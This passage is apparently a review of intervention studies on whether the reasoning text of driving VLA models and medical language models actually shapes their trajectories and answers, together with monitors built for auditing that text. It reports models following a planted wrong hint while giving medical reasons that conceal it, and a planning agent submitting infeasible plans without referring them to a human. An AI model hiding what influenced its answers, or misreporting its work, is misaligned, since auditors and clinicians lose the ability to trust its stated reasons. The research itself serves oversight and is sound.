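| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |
| A text ORION once wrote before braking | −0.43 m |
| The words of that text in random order | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| The word "depicts", 150 times | −3.72 m |

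Text about a pedestrian made the car plan to go further. When the simulated car drove with that text at every step, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. The text that ORION had written before braking did slow the car, even though it described a clear road and recommended keeping the current speed. Shuffling the words of that text made no real difference, and repeating one meaningless word to the same length had almost twice the effect.

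Editing ORION's text changes its trajectory, but not because of what the text means. An auditor who checked only whether edits changed the plan would have judged ORION faithful. Adding a nonsense text of the same length as a control takes little extra work, and in this case it reverses that conclusion. ORION's words and actions probably match well because both respond to the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5's planned distance changed in line with the meaning of the inserted sentences. On an empty city street, a sentence about stopping for a stationary car shortened the distance the model planned to travel over two seconds by 0.39 metres on average, and one about stopping for a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. On a suburban route, the sentences about stopping also shortened the distance, and the one about accelerating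 lengthened it.

These changes are small for a single planning step, but they add up when the car drives the altered plans, because each new plan starts from a speed the previous one has already reduced. After 5.9 seconds with the stationary-car sentence, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than in the unedited runs (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0), which is about 12 km/h slower on average. The pedestrian sentence reduced the distance by 14.9 metres (7.9 to 21.9). The acceleration sentence had no measurable effect on this street. On the suburban route, however, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four unedited runs, and its reasoning text described speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the acceleration sentence replaced that text, the model finished the route every time.

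The older Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same directions but more weakly: 0.07 metres less for the car and 0.04 metres less for the pedestrian.

Nguyen and colleagues then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text describing a clear road at every step. Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped without the inserted text. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. The researchers infer that text can override the images only when the obstacle isn't visually prominent. Four runs per condition are too few to locate that limit or to show whether the pedestrian's position mattered. Even if the text caused a collision with the stopped car half the time, there would be about a one in sixteen chance of seeing no collisions in four runs.

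Testing in CARLA probably also exaggerates the text's influence on both Alpamayo models. NVIDIA trained them on real roads, so the simulator's artificial images probably give them weaker evidence against a false sentence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of their Alpamayo effects as upper limits, although they expect the directions of the effects to hold on real footage. This caveat doesn't apply to ORION, whose training images came from CARLA.

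### Comparing each edit with a rewording and a blank camera

Manalu and colleagues ran their edits on recorded real-world driving. They tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM, and AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models on 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, which has the input format the Alpamayo models expect. They edited each model's own text in five ways:

- Delete removes the text.
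- Filler replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- Swap brings in the decision sentence from another scene.
- Mistake has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- Negate uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, so that a stop for a pedestrian becomes a clear path and no need to stop.

From the effect of each edit they subtracted that of a harmless rewording. In their notation, *a*_self is the trajectory from the model's own text, *a*_T the trajectory after edit *T*, *a*_para the trajectory after the rewording, and D the displacement between two trajectories. The effect of the edit in one scene is

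Δ_T = D(*a*_T, *a*_self) − D(*a*_para, *a*_self)

Suppose that in one scene the mistake edit moves Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by 0.80 metres, averaged over all its points, and the rewording moves it by 0.16 metres (both values are invented). The effect of the changed meaning is then 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64 metres. The measured effect for this edit averaged 0.639 metres over all the scenes and three random seeds.

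For comparison, Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras, which moved the same model's trajectories by 3.28 metres. The mistake edit moved them by 0.639 metres, about 19% as far. The figure was 18% for negate, 14% for swap, 3% for filler and 0.2% for delete. The table gives the average displacements for all the models, in metres.

| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
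|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The trajectories of AutoVLA and ORION change more when their text is removed than when its meaning is changed. ORION's value for the mistake edit is slightly negative, meaning that a harmless rewording moved the trajectory slightly more than a reversed decision did. This is consistent with the simulator result for shuffled and repeated words. Alpamayo-R1 responds clearly to only one of the three edits that change the meaning, while Alpamayo 1.5 responds to all three.

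The delete result for Alpamayo 1.5 may be the most instructive in the table. Removing the text changed the trajectory no more than rewording it did, but replacing it with a wrong decision moved the trajectory by more than half a metre. The model can evidently find much the same plan from the images and motion history alone, but when the text contradicts them, the plan shifts some way towards the text. An experiment that only removed the reasoning would have missed this influence, which is a second reason to be cautious about the ablations by Song and colleagues.

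The 19% share is measured against the model's reaction to blank cameras, so it does not mean that the text determines 19% of the decision. Blank cameras are very unlike anything in the model's training data, and the 3.28 metres may partly reflect odd behaviour caused by that unfamiliarity. If the model had reacted half as strongly to blank cameras, the same text effect would have counted as 39%.

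### Stated directions and removed objects

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs. For scenes in which a model's text stated that it would move left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would produce. The typical endpoints after "left" and "right" were one centimetre apart for Alpamayo 1.5, compared with 7 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

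The edits suggest that Alpamayo's text influences its steering more than AutoVLA's does, even though AutoVLA's text matches its steering more closely. On DriveLM, negating AutoVLA's stated decision moved its trajectory less than 2 centimetres more than rewording it did. The match could come from the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives as input, since an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn. In the CARLA simulator, ORION's text also agreed well with its speed, but the speed depended little on the text's meaning.

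The way the researchers measured direction may also explain the Alpamayo result. They used the sideways position of the trajectory's last point, but the models' texts include nudges, which are small sideways movements within or just outside a lane. At 40 km/h, a car covers 71 metres in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo trajectory. Over that distance, following a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre moves the car about 2.5 metres sideways. If the road bends left and the car nudges half a metre to the right around a parked truck, its last point is still to the left of its initial heading. Unless the measurement corrects for the shape of the road, such a scene counts as a contradiction of the text. Measuring the distance from the centre of the lane would show how many of the 84 mismatches are real.

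Researchers used an image-editing model to erase the object that each vision-language-action (VLA) model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections, and then ran the VLA again. They tested 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The new text never cited the missing object, but the trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed almost the same.

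Object removal is the closest existing test of whether the car braked for the pedestrian or the van. An investigator could erase the pedestrian from the stored frames, leave the van, and see whether the car still brakes. The test would identify the cause whether it acted through the text or the images. Manalu and colleagues have shown that this editing is feasible, although they had to correct the outlines by hand and do a final check of every edited scene. They give examples of the mismatches but no overall rate.

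### Why the results for Alpamayo 1.5 seem to conflict

Nguyen and colleagues call the effect of Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak across the four models. Both groups tested NVIDIA's released weights, and comparing their measurements directly resolves most of the conflict.

The simulator study measured speed, using how far ahead the car planned to go and how far it went. The stated-direction test measured only which side the car ended up on. A model's text could easily affect when it brakes even if the model steers by the lane markings. Speed is also easier to change with a sentence, because a car can nearly always slow down but can move left only if there is free space there.

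The images differed too. Artificial images probably give the model weaker visual evidence than the real footage in PhysicalAI-AV, so the same sentence should have more effect when the images are artificial.

The 20.1 metres and the 19% are not directly comparable, because the first is a distance built up over nearly six seconds of continuous false text and the second is a fraction of another effect for a single plan. Single plans can be compared roughly by converting each change in distance to a steady extra deceleration *b*, which shortens the distance covered in time *t* by ½*bt*². In the simulator, the sentence about a stationary car took 0.39 metres off a two-second plan, which corresponds to about 0.20 m/s². On real footage, the mistake edit moved the last point of the trajectory by 2.09 metres after 6.4 seconds, which corresponds to about 0.10 m/s². The second figure is less precise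 because it includes sideways movement and edits that told the car to speed up. The effects are therefore within about a factor of two of each other, and the larger one comes from the simulator, as expected from the difference in images.

Both are also mild, since stopping from 40 km/h within 40 metres takes about 1.5 m/s². On average, a single sentence about stopping produced a small fraction of that braking. The simulated car responded reliably enough for "strongly causal" to be a fair description, but one plan changed little enough that "weak" is also fair.

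*CausalDriveBench* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with either study. The paper inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene, and Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly identical trajectories, even with both the images and the motion history removed. Another model, OpenREAD, did begin to respond to its text once the images were removed. A model given almost nothing but text should react to it at least a little, so the inserted text may never have reached the cache that Alpamayo's trajectory generator reads. Nobody has yet run the different insertion methods on the same scenes. For now, the two studies that found a response deserve more weight, because they used different images and edits and both found that the meaning of the text mattered.

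### Which Alpamayo weights had reinforcement learning

The *Alpamayo-R1* paper describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded, among other things, agreement between reasoning and trajectory, and reports that this agreement improved by 37%. The downloadable 10-billion-parameter weights, first called Alpamayo-R1 and now Alpamayo 1, did not go through that stage, according to *Alpamayo 1*, NVIDIA's guide to the released code. Alpamayo 1.5 did, according to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026).

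The R1 in these experiments is therefore the version without reinforcement learning, so the 37% improvement does not apply to it. The figure may not apply to Alpamayo 1.5 either, because that model's card repeats it next to a leftover reminder to update the figure for the 10-billion-parameter model.

Alpamayo 1.5 had reinforcement learning that R1 lacked, but it also has a newer underlying language model and more examples of written reasoning in its training data. Its model card lists 3 million, against 700,000 on R1's card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025). Nguyen and colleagues say R1 responds less to its text because it lacked the reinforcement learning, and Manalu and colleagues treat that as the only difference between the models. Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement is a plausible cause of Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response, but only a comparison of one model before and after that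 stage could confirm it.

NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) presents the written reasons as a way to make driving decisions auditable for safety validation. It also describes the Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in data centres and that developers use to train smaller models for the car. A smaller model could learn to reproduce both the sentences and the trajectories without learning any link between them, so a developer would have to repeat the edits on the model that drives the car. None of these experiments covers the successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters and became available in August 2026.

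### When the text is wrong

The collisions with the pedestrian near the kerb happened because Alpamayo 1.5's plan follows its text, which is what an auditor might want. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. Text that influences the driving helps to explain it, but a false sentence can then cause a crash. If the text has no influence, false sentences do no harm, but even true ones don't explain the driving.

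The paper is too generous in offering ORION as the robust alternative. ORION disregards the meaning of its text, but its trajectory still changes by metres when the text becomes long and repetitive, and it speeds up when the text mentions a pedestrian. A planner whose controls never receive the text would be a better example.

The danger of the link depends on how often a model writes something false and how long it keeps doing so. Inserting the clear-road sentence at one planning step lengthened Alpamayo 1.5's two-second plan by only 8 centimetres on the empty city street. In the collision runs, the researchers inserted false text at every step. A model's own errors can also persist, because consecutive camera frames look similar. The errors about imaginary speed bumps and animals lasted long enough to stop the car from finishing the suburban route.

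The text is also likely to be least reliable in the scenes where it most influences the plan. If a pedestrian is small, dark or half hidden, the model is more likely to leave her out of its text, and the images are less able to correct the plan. The kerb experiment supports only half of this argument, because the researchers supplied the false text themselves and so did not test when the model makes such errors.

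Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking the text for invented content before it reaches the trajectory generator, or limiting its influence on safety-critical decisions. The limit could allow text to slow the car but never to cancel braking based on the images. This would probably have prevented the collisions with pedestrians if the image-based check had detected the pedestrians. It would not stop the car from braking for objects that don't exist, which can leave it stranded or cause the driver behind to run into it.

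A one-sided limit would also change how far an auditor could rely on the written reasons to explain the car's actions. "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" could still be the reason the car slowed, but "The road is clear, so I will continue" could be at most part of the reason it continued, because continuing also depended on the image-based check.

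## Experiments that test medical reasoning

Medical researchers have mostly run such interventions on models that answer exam questions. They edit the written reasoning or the question and check whether the model picks a different option. Two groups did this in 2026 and concluded that the reasoning often has little to do with the answer. They may be right about many of the models they tested, but their evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the models were usually right to keep the same answer.

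### Changing the question

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the larger experiment, published in August as *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. (This is a different Xu from the one who proposed a clinical log.) They tested 14 models on 200 multiple-choice medical questions from each of four sets and generated about 364,000 answers with reasoning. They used 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the reasoning trace and 13 to the question. An edit to the question might change the patient's age or sex, turn "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swap "mild" and "severe".

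The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The options were acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. The model identified the condition in its trace, wrote that acetazolamide prevents altitude sickness, and correctly chose it. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, which develops over years in people who live at high altitude. The model's new trace began with "Mountain sickness, also known as acute mountain sickness" and ended with acetazolamide again.

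After each edit of age, sex, negation or severity, Xu and colleagues recorded whether the new trace mentioned the changed detail and whether the answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edits on 11 open models. It leaves out GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 because the researchers stored only these models' post-edit answers.

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
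| Trace does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The mountain sickness example belongs in the bottom left cell. Xu and colleagues call the share in that cell the chain-decoupling rate and use it as their main measure of unfaithfulness. The rate ranged from 26% for Meditron-7B to 96% for BioMistral-7B. Searching for a word can miss a paraphrase, so they also had a language model judge whether each trace used the new detail. The overall rate barely changed, at 74.3%.

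### What an unchanged answer can prove

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and in 98.5% of cases both considered the original answer at least defensible. The original answer to the mountain sickness question is defensible too, because doctors have also used acetazolamide for the chronic form and none of the other three options is clearly better. A model that read every edited question perfectly would therefore have kept its answer nearly every time, so the fault in the bottom left cell can only lie in the trace.

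A trace that doesn't reflect the edit is badly grounded, but it may still have produced the answer. A model that forms a strict chain chooses its answer from its trace alone. If such a model misreads "chronic" as "acute", it writes the same trace as before and picks the same answer. This case is counted in the bottom left cell, even though the trace completely determined the answer. Cases from a model that ignores its own trace can be counted there too, so the 72.9% doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of model.

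The bottom right cell is better evidence against the traces. In 16.6% of cases, the answer changed although the trace never mentioned the edit, which suggests that the new detail affected the answer without going through the trace. However, the edit could have changed the trace in some other way that affected the answer, as when a patient's age determines which true facts a model mentions. The answer also changed more often when the trace mentioned the new detail (28% of those cases) than when it didn't (19%), which is, if anything, weak evidence that the trace and the answer change together.

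A trace can also omit a detail without being faulty. Roughly 60% of these edits changed only the patient's age or sex, judging by how often each kind of edit could be applied, and a sensible trace about a broken wrist might mention neither. Some edits may also have produced questions that made little sense, for example by changing a man with an enlarged prostate into a woman. One of the two clinicians judged 27% of the edited questions clinically invalid, and the other judged 6% invalid.

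### Damaging the trace

Xu and colleagues also damaged the traces directly, for example by cutting off the second half, deleting a step or swapping two neighbouring steps. They then had each model continue from the damaged text to an answer. Across the 14 models, the typical change in accuracy was about zero. GPT-4o stayed at 85%, and Mistral-7B gained 1.7 percentage points.

Accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change, because some go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. Mistral-7B changed 30% of its answers when the researchers cut its trace short. It also changed 23% when they replaced a few words with synonyms, so much of the first effect was probably sensitivity to any disturbance. Qwen2.5-14B changed 17% of its answers when they cut its trace short, but almost none when they reworded it. Subtracting the effect of rewording, as Manalu and colleagues did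 for driving models, leaves a contribution from the text that does not appear in the accuracy figures.

The edits were also fairly mild. A model given half a trace can regenerate the rest because it still has the whole question. One edit changed a number, but it could be any number in the trace, including the "2" in "Step 2". None of the edits to the trace reversed a medical claim, for instance by inserting "acetazolamide is dangerous at altitude". The experiment therefore shows that these models can usually recover from a damaged trace, but not how they respond to one whose reasoning clearly supports the wrong answer.

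In a third test, Xu and colleagues asked nine of the open models for an answer with and without reasoning. The models typically scored 0.4 points higher when answering directly. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave 95 models 87 tasks based on real clinical text, such as extracting diagnoses from patient records. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, and weaker models generally lost more.

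These comparisons measure whether writing out reasons improves a model's answers, not whether the reasons influence those answers. A large drop in score may even be a sign that they do. In Xu and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 12 points lower when it reasoned first. Unless the longer format itself caused the errors, the written reasons must have led the model to some wrong answers.

### Removing the evidence a model cites

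Most of the models in that experiment have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or 2024. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) tested stronger models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these too. The paper's tests, other than the ratings by physicians and lay people, used 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

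In the ablation test, each model had to list up to five reasoning steps, each including an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" in the question and asked it again. On average, redacting a step's quotation changed GPT-5's answer for 10% of steps, Gemini's for 11% and Claude's for 12%.

The redaction removes a fact from the question, not a step from the reasoning, and the model then writes a completely new trace. The test therefore measures how much the answer depends on each cited fact, but it cannot show whether the answer depends on the text the model wrote about that fact.

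Even for the facts, a low percentage is hard to interpret. One question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. These findings suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. A model cited all three. When the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned his several hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the silver hair and vacuoles remained. A good doctor would give the same diagnosis after the redaction, but citing the infections the first time would still have been honest.

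Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, and take this as a further sign that the stated reasons were not the real ones. Their figures don't show that removal helped more often, because the two rates are percentages of different totals. For GPT-5, redaction turned 5% of right answers wrong and 31% of wrong answers right. But GPT-5 had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so the average redaction lost it about 4.6 right answers and gained it about 2.5. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

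Removing all of a model's stated reasons at once would address the problem of overlapping evidence. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a way to do this for software that matches patients to clinical trials. When the software rejects a patient, a language model edits the patient's chart to remove every stated obstacle and change nothing else. A second model checks the edit, and the software runs again. If it still rejects the patient, something other than the stated obstacles must have been enough to cause the rejection. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) uses a simpler version for clinical questions, deleting the medical concepts a model cites and recording whether its answer changes.

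An auditor could test the acne prescription in the same way. If the rationale lists "patient not pregnant" as a reason for the retinoid cream, she can change the file to show a pregnancy and run the model again. Most retinoids are unsuitable in pregnancy, so here the correct plan does change, and an unchanged prescription would be alarming. The result is far easier to interpret than in either exam experiment because the edit should change the plan.

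### Wrong hints

In their hint experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The right answer had not changed, so a model that switched to the suggested option made a mistake, and the researchers knew what had caused it.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the suggested option | Mentioned the hint |
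|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | Almost never |

Claude acknowledged the hint more often but was no less likely to follow it. It chose the suggested option 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. The researchers searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler acknowledgements.

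A model might reasonably treat such a line as an instruction from the user, so the 74% to 85% may exaggerate how easily a doubtful remark in a real patient file would mislead it. It is more worrying that GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for answers they had evidently chosen because of the hint, without acknowledging the hint. As Zaman and Srivastava argue, such an omission hides where the answer came from but doesn't prove that the written reasoning had no influence.

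A referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis could have the same effect in practice. The prescribing model might adopt the diagnosis but cite only symptoms in its rationale, which would give an investigator no reason to suspect the letter. If the log includes the letter, the investigator can remove it, rerun the model and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### Use of reasoning or deference to text

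If a model's answer changes when an experimenter inserts an edited trace, the model may have used the text as its own reasoning, or it may have deferred to medical statements it is given. Bhowal and Mahanta (July 2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Position, Not Provenance*, using LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, models that answer questions about medical images.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to change one clinical detail in each model's reasoning trace and to work out which answer would follow. For example, LLaVA-Med wrote that the outline of the heart appeared enlarged. If the edited text describes a heart of normal size, the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" should change from yes to no. The researchers gave the model the edited text in two ways. In the first, they put it in the prompt under the label "Evidence" and told the model to trust it. In the second, they put it in place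 of the model's own reasoning, so that the model had only to continue with the answer. They did the same with a rewording that did not change the meaning.

| Text and position | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edited detail, as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited detail, as the model's own trace | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Rewording, as outside evidence | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Rewording, as the model's own trace | 3.3% | 0.5% |

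The first two rows give the share of answers that changed to the one implied by the edit, and the last two give the share that changed at all. Both models followed the edited trace in most cases, and rewording had very little effect, so the meaning of the text mattered. If the models were deferring to supplied text, the edits should have worked best when labelled as evidence. With that label, they worked less than half as well for LLaVA-Med. The difference for MedGemma was small, about 5 points on the questions that allowed a direct comparison.

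Further controls showed some deference in MedGemma. Without the instruction to trust the text, its rate of changed answers fell from 55.9% to 46.9%, and it followed a note from "a medical student" slightly less often than the identical note from "a senior radiologist". LLaVA-Med showed no such difference between the student and the radiologist. It changed its answer much less often when the prompt described the text as "your own earlier finding" (18%) than as "evidence" (38%). Telling a model that it wrote a text evidently does not have the same effect as placing the text in its trace, so a researcher who can only use the prompt may badly underestimate the trace's influence.

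The experiment shows that a false claim in a trace can carry through to the answer. But Bhowal and Mahanta go too far when they conclude that an auditor who reads such a trace "is reading the thing that produced the answer". The model can also use the image directly, so it might still reach its usual answer without any trace. The edited sentence often came close to stating the answer, and the model only had to say yes or no. LLaVA-Med was right on just 57% of ordinary yes-or-no questions, so the image probably did little to counter the edit.

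The influence also depended on the type of detail. When the edit changed whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med followed it 86% of the time and MedGemma 74%. When the edit swapped left and right, LLaVA-Med followed it 17% of the time and MedGemma 47%, though from only 29 and 38 cases. An auditor should be especially wary of a trace that names a side, since operating on the wrong side is a well-known surgical error.

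The driving experiments produced a similar pattern. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning hardly changed its trajectory, but replacing it with a false decision moved the trajectory by more than half a metre. In medicine, damaging the reasoning trace left accuracy about the same, while contradicting it changed most answers. The medical comparison is less direct because different groups applied the two kinds of edit to different models, and nobody has yet tried both on the same medical model. Trajectories are also a more sensitive measure than exam answers. A trajectory can shift by ten centimetres, but an exam answer either changes or stays the same, so a trace that made a model slightly less sure of its answer would appear to have no effect.

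### Agents that plan radiotherapy

Written reasoning may matter more for treatment plans than for exam questions, because later steps in a plan depend on earlier results. An exam question comes with four or five possible answers, and a model may recognise the right one from training. To plan a treatment, a model has to choose a drug or a machine setting, a dose and a schedule, and often adjust the plan several times. Evidence on this difference is limited, and the best of it comes from radiotherapy.

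In radiotherapy, software calculates how strong each beam should be so that the tumour gets enough radiation and the organs around it don't get too much. A human planner sets a priority for each of these goals, looks at the resulting dose and adjusts the priorities until the plan is acceptable. Several groups now use a language model for this work. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025), for instance, the agent has to write out its reasoning before each change.

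Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025), in *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning*, examined the text such an agent produces. Their system, SAGE, planned single high-dose treatments for 41 patients with brain tumours, once using QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and once using Llama 3.1-70B, which was not. On the main measures, the QwQ plans did not differ significantly from those of human planners. The researchers then used a script to search both models' output for phrases typical of deliberation. The script found 457 instances of checking a limit in advance and 609 of weighing one goal against another in QwQ's output, compared with 0 and 7 in Llama's.

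Nusrat and colleagues describe these traces as auditable logs. But the script counted words such as "then", "instead" and "balance", which a model that writes long passages of reasoning will use more often anyway. The counts show that QwQ-32B's text reads like deliberation, but they don't show that the deliberation set the priorities, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't establish causation. The two models also differ in size and training, so the better plans can't be attributed to the reasoning either.

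### Forty runs, less one

A later study, *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026), compared what SAGE said with what it did, using the logs of 39 planning runs from the summer of 2026. In 35 runs, the plan met every goal. In the other four, one goal kept failing until the agent reached its limit of ten attempts. The agent correctly named the failing goals in all 88 of its replies, so its traces were well grounded in that respect. But it never stopped or asked for help, because its instructions gave it no way to do so.

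One run had an additional rule that the agent was to write "not feasible with priorities" if the maximum dose to the tumour was still too high after four attempts. The dose was too high in all ten attempts, but the agent never wrote the phrase. Based on the log, the likely reason is that the software showed the model only its three most recent attempts and did not give it the attempt number. In its trace at the seventh attempt, the model counted the three attempts it could see and put off the warning.

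This trace helps an investigator because it points to missing information, and the record of the inputs confirms that the information was missing. It is only one case, and the explanation remains a hypothesis until someone reruns the attempt with its number included. If the agent then writes the warning, the investigator has found the fault.

Nusrat and Thind also built a set of planning tasks with known correct decisions, some of them impossible by design. Suppose a tumour region and the jawbone share 100 small cubes of tissue. The goals allow at most 40 cubes of the tumour region to get too little radiation and at most 30 cubes of jawbone to get too much. Each shared cube must break one goal or the other, which makes 100 violations where the goals permit 70. In general, no plan can work if

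*O* > *m* + *n*

where *O* is the number of shared cubes and *m* and *n* are the two allowances. The right decision is to refer the request to a human.

A short program that did this arithmetic referred 9 of 10 such cases. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial OpenAI model, had the same numbers but referred the case in only 5 of 20 attempts. In the other 15, it tried three times to improve the plan and then submitted it with a list of the goals it had missed. The list was accurate, but a physicist who read it would not learn that the request was impossible and might well spend hours trying to improve the plan.

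Neither study of SAGE edited a reasoning trace, so the effect of its reasoning on its plans is unknown. The same seems to be true of every other agent that plans radiotherapy, calculates doses or draws up care over several visits. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review revised in October, found only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that tested stated reasoning by removing parts of it. The review was not exhaustive and does not include the experiment by Xu and colleagues, but both experiments used exam questions.

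The OpenGray tasks would suit the missing experiment because a researcher can rerun them and knows the correct decision in advance. The researcher could insert "the two goals cannot both be met" into an agent's trace on an impossible case and check whether the agent refers the case to a human, then insert the same sentence on a difficult but feasible case, where an agent that followed its trace would wrongly give up.

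## Studies that compare stated reasons with the scene and the plan

Editing a model's text or images requires the model itself, which a manufacturer may refuse to provide. An auditor who has only the logs can still compare each reasoning trace with the camera images and the trajectory recorded with it. Researchers have tried this on NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. Mismatches identified dangerous plans fairly well, but some of the published percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose scenes or scored the text.

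### Reading 150 traces against the video

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 trace-trajectory pairs from Alpamayo 1.5 by running the model in a simulator on scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. Annotators first judged each trace without looking at the trajectory. A trace counted as reliable if its claims about the scene were true and visible in the images, its proposed manoeuvre was safe, and its stated reason plausibly justified that manoeuvre.

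Of the 150 traces, 100 passed. Among the 50 that failed, 43 misdescribed the scene, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were incoherent (6 traces failed on two counts). One trace, for example, proposed keeping distance from a lead vehicle that was in the next lane. Reliability varied a lot with the manoeuvre: 61 of 75 traces about keeping the lane passed, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding. Eight traces are too few to estimate a pass rate for yielding, but the pattern makes sense, because a vehicle directly ahead is easy to see, while the model has to infer who has priority or whether a gap is big enough.

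For the 100 reliable traces, the annotators then judged whether the trajectory performed the stated manoeuvre and, separately, whether it would create a hazard.

| | Unsafe plan | Safe plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory does something else | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Trajectory matches the trace | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Of the inconsistent plans, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. If consistency were unrelated to safety, seven or more of the nine unsafe plans would be inconsistent in only about one in a thousand samples of this size. The size of the difference is much less certain, because one more unsafe plan among the consistent ones would cut the ratio of the two rates from about ten to less than seven.

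Part of the association comes from the study's design. The annotators had already excluded traces that proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, so a trajectory that matched its trace performed a manoeuvre they considered safe. A car on the road has no annotators to exclude such traces, and its plan can be unsafe because it follows the trace. Across all 150 pairs, 17 plans were unsafe, so the share was higher among the pairs with unreliable traces (8 of 50) than among those with reliable ones (9 of 100).

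The rates also describe this collection, not ordinary driving. Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety and favoured runs that produced kinds of decision they had not yet collected, which is probably why lane changes are so common in the sample. If the reliability for each manoeuvre stayed the same, about 79% of the traces would be reliable on a drive with 95% lane keeping and 5% lane changes, compared with 67% in the sample. The labels are somewhat uncertain too. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone. A second agreed on nearly all of the ten pairs they both labelled, but in a separate set of hazardous scenes, two annotators agreed on reliability in only 13 of 19 cases.

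### Why a monitor needs to know where the lane is

Nobody can read ten plans a second, so Yu and colleagues built three automatic monitors and tested them on the 100 reliable pairs.

The simplest uses a list of 200 phrases to turn the trace into manoeuvre labels, and thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature to turn the trajectory into labels of the same kind. It raises an alarm if they don't match. (This monitor is a reconstruction of the check that NVIDIA used as a training reward for Alpamayo-R1, and may differ from the original.)

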